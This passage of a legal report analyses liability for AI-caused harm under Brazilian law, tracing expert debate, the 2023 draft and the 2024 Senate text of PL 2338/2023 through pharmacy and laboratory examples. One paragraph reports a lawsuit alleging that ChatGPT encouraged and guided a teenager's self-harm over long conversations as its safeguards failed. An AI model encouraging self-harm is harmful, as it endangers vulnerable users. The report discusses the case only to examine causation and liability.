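The same figures support a better argument for the fault rule. If the tool earns R$200,000 a year before these costs, a careful company loses R$60,000 a year under strict liability and may withdraw it. Under the fault rule, the company earns R$100,000 a year, while the four remaining victims bear R$160,000 of harm. Society loses from the withdrawal only if the tool is worth at least R$60,000 a year more to its users than they pay for it. Strict liability can therefore deter useful products, but it does so by making companies pay for harm that victims would otherwise bear.

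Medon had asked the panel about innovation in May. Mulholland recalled that similar predictions were made about the Consumer Defense Code in 1990, but industry kept developing. She added that under strict liability a company can still contest causation and has a known rule to plan around. Her example shows that strict liability and innovation can coexist, but not how many products companies abandoned because of strict liability. Rosenvald suggested keeping companies strictly liable but rewarding those that exceed their safety duties.

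At another panel that day, Ricardo Campos of the University of Frankfurt cited a study of 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. It found that the European data protection regulation had led to the withdrawal of about a third of the available apps. This finding is evidence that legal burdens can remove products from a market, but it concerns the cost of complying with data protection law and offers little evidence about the effects of liability rules.

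ABO2O accepted that judges could reverse the burden of proof case by case when one party had more technical knowledge than the other, which would meet part of the critics' concern. This might have helped the laboratory more than removing the words "fault-based liability" from the bill.

### What Souza said about the bill

Souza spoke that afternoon on a panel about regulatory instruments for innovation, representing both UERJ and ITS Rio. He praised article 7, VII, which encouraged regulatory sandboxes, impact assessments and self-regulation by sector, calling it a "very happy" feature of the bill. He did not mention article 6, VI, or civil liability, so his praise cannot count as support for the fault rule.

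Two of his remarks have some bearing on liability. He said Brazil's experience with the internet showed that not every new technology requires a new law. This fits his 2018 claim about existing law and Schreiber's position, but it favours neither fault nor strict liability. He also wanted AI impact reports to identify risks and lead to changes in the tool itself. If a court could obtain such a report, a victim might use it to show that a company had known of a danger and done nothing, which would help most under a fault rule.

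In the liability debate that morning, Sampaio had credited Souza with dividing AI into systems that replace human conduct, such as self-driving cars, and systems that analyse data and only make recommendations. She cited his contribution to the book that Tepedino and Silva edited. She drew her own conclusion from the distinction, arguing against a single liability rule. Souza had to leave early and did not return to the subject.

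## How did the liability rules change in PL 2338/2023?

Three of the four speakers on the May 2022 panel advised the Commission of Jurists to leave civil liability out of the AI bill, but the Commission wrote a chapter on it. Pacheco (2023), a senator, filed the Commission's draft as *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*. The draft combined strict liability for the riskier systems with presumed fault for the others. The text that the Senate passed in December 2024 dropped both rules. Under that text, courts would apply the existing codes, use criteria in the bill to choose a liability rule, and have to reverse the burden of proof in some cases.

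### Liability by level of risk

Article 27 of the 2023 bill required a supplier or operator to repair in full any harm its AI system caused, however autonomous the system was. A supplier was anyone who developed a system to put it on the market or use it in a service under their own name, even for free. An operator was anyone who used a system for their own benefit, except in personal, non-professional activities. The wording on autonomy settled the question that separates Albiani from Souza and Padrão, since a developer could not have argued that it owed less because the system had acted on its own.

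Liability was strict for high-risk and excessive-risk systems. The high-risk list in article 17 included credit scoring, recruitment, health applications and self-driving cars that could injure people. The bill banned excessive-risk systems, such as those that exploit a person's age or disability to induce harmful behaviour. For all other systems, the court would have presumed fault.

The strict rule went further than the Consumer Defense Code in one respect. The Code releases a supplier that proves its product had no defect, but Article 28 contained no such defence. A company could avoid liability only by proving that it had not circulated, used or profited from the system, or that the harm came exclusively from the victim, a third party or an unavoidable event outside the business. It would therefore not have been able to use the defence Rosenvald foresaw, that a machine working perfectly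 has no defect.

The same list fits presumed fault badly because it does not mention careful conduct. A victim could have argued that even a careful company had to pay. The better reading is that a company could have avoided liability by proving it took care, since otherwise there would be little point in giving it the burden of proof on fault.

Article 13 required the supplier to assess every system's level of risk before launch. This classification affected liability, so the supplier had a financial reason to choose a low category. The public authority could reclassify the system later. It could also add new uses to the list, for example because a type of system was opaque or had already caused harm. The liability articles left open whether a court could depart from the supplier's classification.

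The bill also addressed the lack of evidence that makes it hard to sue over opaque systems. Anyone affected by a decision could request a free explanation, which the company had to provide within 15 days, or 30 in complex cases. The explanation had to cover the main factors, the data and their source. Before going to court, a rejected borrower could therefore have learned that their address was decisive. Companies behind high-risk systems also had to keep automatic logs and document their design decisions, although the bill protected trade secrets.

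### The pharmacy and the laboratory under the 2023 bill

Article 29 kept consumer cases under the Consumer Defense Code, so the customer harmed by the pharmacy's app could still have collected the full R$40,000 from either company. The bill would have mattered to the customer mainly if a court found that the app had no defect. In that case, the customer could have sought compensation under article 27 instead, because the bill treated health apps as high-risk.

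The Commission moved away from the fault rule but left doubt about joint liability. Its text made suppliers and operators of high-risk systems strictly liable "to the extent of their participation in the harm", which could be read as limiting what each company owes, like the disputed limit in PL 21/2020. But the same article required them to repair the harm in full, which supports a claim against either for the whole sum.

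The supplements laboratory had more to gain, because it would no longer have had to prove negligence. If a court treated its dosage tool as a health application, liability would have been strict. Otherwise the supplier would have had to prove that it had been careful, for instance with tests from before the release. In both cases the laboratory would still have had to prove causation, and might have had to sue both companies to recover all its losses.

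### What Souza told the senators

The Senate created a temporary committee on 15 August 2023 to examine the Commission's work and the related bills, according to the 2024 report by its rapporteur, Gomes. Souza testified on 26 October. Senado Federal's *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2023) lists him as a consultant to Abranet, an internet industry association whose more than 400 members include payment companies and access providers. He told the senators that he was representing Abranet that day, so his testimony is not evidence of ITS Rio's position.

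Souza opened by saying that AI cuts across the whole economy and is not a sector. He expected that a company without AI would soon seem as strange as one without the internet, so he disliked the bill's term "person affected by artificial intelligence systems", which made an everyday experience sound exceptional. He did not mention civil liability in his speech or in his closing remarks, which were about copyright.

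His premise nevertheless has a consequence for liability that he did not draw. If nearly every company uses AI, a special rule for harm caused by AI gradually becomes the general rule for business. A haulier that planned its routes with AI would have faced presumed fault for harm the software caused, while a competitor that planned them without AI would have stayed under the ordinary fault rule until it adopted AI too. Congress might want such a change, but it would be reforming the general law of liability through a bill about one technology.

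Souza also considered "supplier" and "operator" too few categories for a chain that runs from development and training to customisation, sale and maintenance. He asked about companies that make foundation models (general models on which others build applications), giving GPT and Llama as examples. Article 27 bound only suppliers and operators, so a company outside both definitions would not have been liable under it.

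The developer in the pharmacy example would probably have counted as a supplier, because it licensed its model commercially and article 13 mentioned suppliers of general-purpose systems. A contractor that only adjusted the model or prepared its training data would have been harder to classify. Souza did not propose a new category, and his remarks do not show whether Abranet wanted more potential defendants or fewer.

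Among the other speakers, Adriana Rollo of the International Association of Artificial Intelligence said that existing laws already gave individuals remedies, and asked for a coherent rather than punitive liability regime. Leonardo Parentoni of the Federal University of Minas Gerais saw no sense in imposing liability for a system that reads medical scans, since it only suggests options to a doctor. He compared this to blaming a knife manufacturer for a murder, and thought heavier regulation was justified only where AI replaces all or most of a human decision.

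Parentoni's distinction resembles the one Sampaio credited to Souza. It makes sense for a scan that a doctor checks, but not for the pharmacy's app, whose customer isn't trained to spot a wrong dose. The knife comparison is weaker still, because a wrong dose is less like a stabbing than like a defective blade that snaps and injures the cook, for which the manufacturer is liable.

Parentoni and Ana Carla Bliacheriene of the University of São Paulo objected more strongly to how the bill measured risk, arguing that risk lies in a particular application or activity and not in a whole sector. Article 17 listed "applications in the health area" without further limits, which could have made a hospital strictly liable for errors by a tool that only books appointments. Estela Aranha of the Ministry of Justice defended stringent requirements for systems that affect health. She pointed out that the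 US regulator, the FDA, already asks makers of medical devices where their data came from and how they tested the product.

### What the Senate passed

The committee met to consider the bill on 5 December 2024, as Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024) record. Five days later the full Senate approved a substitute text, according to the procedural record of the Senado Federal. Mulholland (2026), in *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso*, quotes three liability articles from the text now before Congress:

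- Article 35 leaves consumer cases under the Consumer Defense Code.
- Article 36 leaves other harm caused by AI agents' systems under the Civil Code and special laws. Unless the law provides otherwise, the choice of liability regime must take account of the system's autonomy and degree of risk, the nature of the agents involved, and any regime that already applies to them.
- Article 37 requires the judge to reverse the burden of proof if the victim is at a disadvantage, or if the way the system works makes proof excessively burdensome.

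The criteria in article 36 closely follow those that specialists proposed in their 2021 open letter against PL 21/2020, and they give the parties just as little guidance before a dispute. It is also unclear how the criteria fit with the Civil Code's fault rule and its risk clause. A judge could treat a system's high-risk status as a sign that the company's activity is risky by nature. That would give courts a clearer reason to apply the risk clause, which they have rarely used, but article 36 does not require them to.

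The 2023 bill made a system's autonomy irrelevant to the duty to compensate, but article 36 now lists it as a criterion without specifying whether it counts for or against strict liability. A victim can argue that a system acting without supervision is more dangerous and calls for strict liability, while a developer can argue that developers should not be strictly liable for decisions they did not make. The victim's reading is more convincing because the article places autonomy in the same item as risk, but the developer's argument was not available under the 2023 bill.

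Article 37 is the main gain for victims. It makes reversal of the burden of proof mandatory once its conditions are met, whereas reversal under the Consumer Defense Code is discretionary. It also protects a business like the laboratory. The article refers to the requirements of civil liability in general, which should include causation. The 2023 bill presumed only fault, so it gave victims less help with proving causation, which is harder.

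Suppose the laboratory shows that it had to destroy the batch and that the tool recommended the doses, but cannot inspect the model to find out why the tool went wrong. Under article 37, the companies would have to explain the error or lose on that point. They could still use test records to argue that they had been careful. Whether this defence succeeded would depend on the regime the judge chose under article 36.

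| | Existing law | Bill as filed in 2023 | Senate text of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the customer prove fault? | No | No | No |
| What can the customer claim from either company? | R$40,000 | R$40,000 | R$40,000 |
| Must the laboratory prove fault? | Usually yes | No | Depends on the regime, but the judge must reverse the burden if proof is too hard |
| Who must prove causation in the laboratory's case? | The laboratory | The laboratory | The companies, if the judge reverses the burden on this point |
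| What can the laboratory claim from a supplier with 70% of the responsibility? | R$40,000 if both companies are jointly liable | R$28,000 if "extent" is a cap | R$40,000 if both companies are jointly liable |

The last row shows another advantage of the Senate text. None of the three articles repeats the phrase about the extent of participation, so the codes' rules on joint liability still apply. However, the laboratory is still exposed to any term in its own contract that limits the supplier's liability. Under the 2023 bill, the laboratory could at least have argued that the duty to repair harm in full overrode that term.

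### Did victims lose by the change?

Mulholland describes the abandonment of the two-tier regime as a setback that weakens the protection of victims and the preventive function of civil liability. In her view, the new articles largely repeat existing duties. She also argues that referring cases to the codes is not neutral, because doing so hides what is specific to AI and leaves many victims unable to prove their claims.

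At the 2022 panel, she wanted liability left out of the bill, but she now criticizes the bill for not creating its own liability regime. She acknowledges the opposing view of Gustavo Tepedino and Rodrigo da Guia Silva, who argue that new questions do not necessarily need new legal solutions.

One of Mulholland's cases is a lawsuit that a teenager's parents brought against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025 after their son's suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged and guided his self-harm over months of conversation. OpenAI expressed regret and acknowledged that its safeguards can fail in long interactions. Mulholland asks how far answers generated by sampling from probabilities can count as the cause of a person's own act.

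The case supports her concern about causation better than her preference for the risk tiers. The 2023 list of high-risk uses did not include general-purpose chatbots as such, so the bill would probably only have presumed fault. In Brazil, a family that could rely on the Consumer Defense Code would already not have to prove fault. It would still have to deal with causation, and the earlier draft had no special rule to help with that.

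Mulholland's own answer is "algorithmic causation", a concept still being developed. Courts would consider how likely a given configuration of a system is to produce a given type of harm, whether the risk was foreseeable, and how much each company contributed. In an invented example, a credit model with faulty data rejects 30 of every 100 applicants of a certain kind, and would reject only 10 with correct data. The fault causes 20 of the 30 rejections, but no applicant can prove that theirs was one of them. If courts strictly require individual proof, all 30 lose. Under a probabilistic approach, each has a two-thirds chance of having been wrongly rejected. If each rejection cost R$6,000, a court could award each of the 30 the full amount or two-thirds of it, R$4,000, and her definition does not settle which.

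Article 37 would help these applicants by making the lender prove that it would have rejected them anyway, although it gives the judge no method for weighing statistical evidence. The change from the 2023 bill therefore mainly hurts non-consumers who need to avoid a dispute over fault. Consumers can rely on strict liability under both versions, and victims who cannot prove causation may do better under the Senate text.

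Some cultural organisations wanted much more. In a letter to senators published by Pro-Música Brasil (2024), which represents record companies, they asked for AI developers to face strict liability and bear the burden of proof in every case. That would be simple for victims but imprecise. In the pharmacy example, most of the responsibility belongs to the company that switched off the dosage check, not the model's developer. If the developer always bore the burden of proof, it might also have to disprove the customer's claim for lost earnings, even though the customer has the evidence.

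Businesses have their own reason to dislike open criteria. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais, complained that the lack of a specific AI law creates legal uncertainty, and called for clear rules that promote innovation. Article 36 provides little clarity on liability. A supplier pricing its product or buying insurance would have to guess which regime a judge will choose after an accident. The 2023 bill was stricter but easier to plan around, at least for uses clearly on the list.

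Under the Senate text, a judge must still consider a system's risk classification, but article 12 now says only that a company "may" assess the risk before launch. In a March 2026 technical note, CGI.br, the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, recommends making this assessment compulsory, with a simpler version for small companies and low-impact systems. It argues that a company that has not assessed its system cannot know which regulatory duties apply. An assessment would also help in court, because without one a judge may have to reconstruct the level of risk years later, and the victim loses a document that could show what the company knew at launch.

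The same note suggests that the Senate narrowed access to explanations. According to CGI.br, systems that are not high-risk, generative or general-purpose only have to meet duties to inform people about the interaction, protect data and avoid discrimination. The 2023 bill gave the same rights to people affected by any system. Marcela Mattiuzzo of the competition and consumer institute Ibrac criticised this at the October hearing as poorly matched to a risk-based law. Victims of simpler systems may again have to rely mainly on the data protection law for evidence before a lawsuit.

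### The wait for the Chamber

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025. If the Chamber amends the text, the amendments go back to the Senate, which helps explain why the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, wanted an agreement with the Senate before a vote. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* reported that in June 2026 Motta ruled out a vote that week because the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reported that progress depended on talks with the Senate.

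By 16 July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, as Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported. Ribeiro was still the rapporteur in late August, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). The Chamber has since turned to other technology bills, including competition rules for digital markets, whose approval Motta celebrated on 3 December in Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*. By then, the news had reported neither a liability text from Ribeiro nor a vote on PL 2338/2023. CGI.br has asked the Chamber to give the public enough time to examine Ribeiro's text before the final vote.

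The Civil Code may change before the AI bill does. According to Senado Notícias' *Comissão define próximos passos para análise da reforma do Código Civil* (2026), a Senate committee is working on PL 4/2025, a reform of the code, and plans to hold more hearings before voting on its final report in the first half of 2027. Because article 36 of the AI bill refers to the Civil Code instead of setting its own rule, any change to the code's fault rule or risk clause would also change who pays for harm caused by AI.
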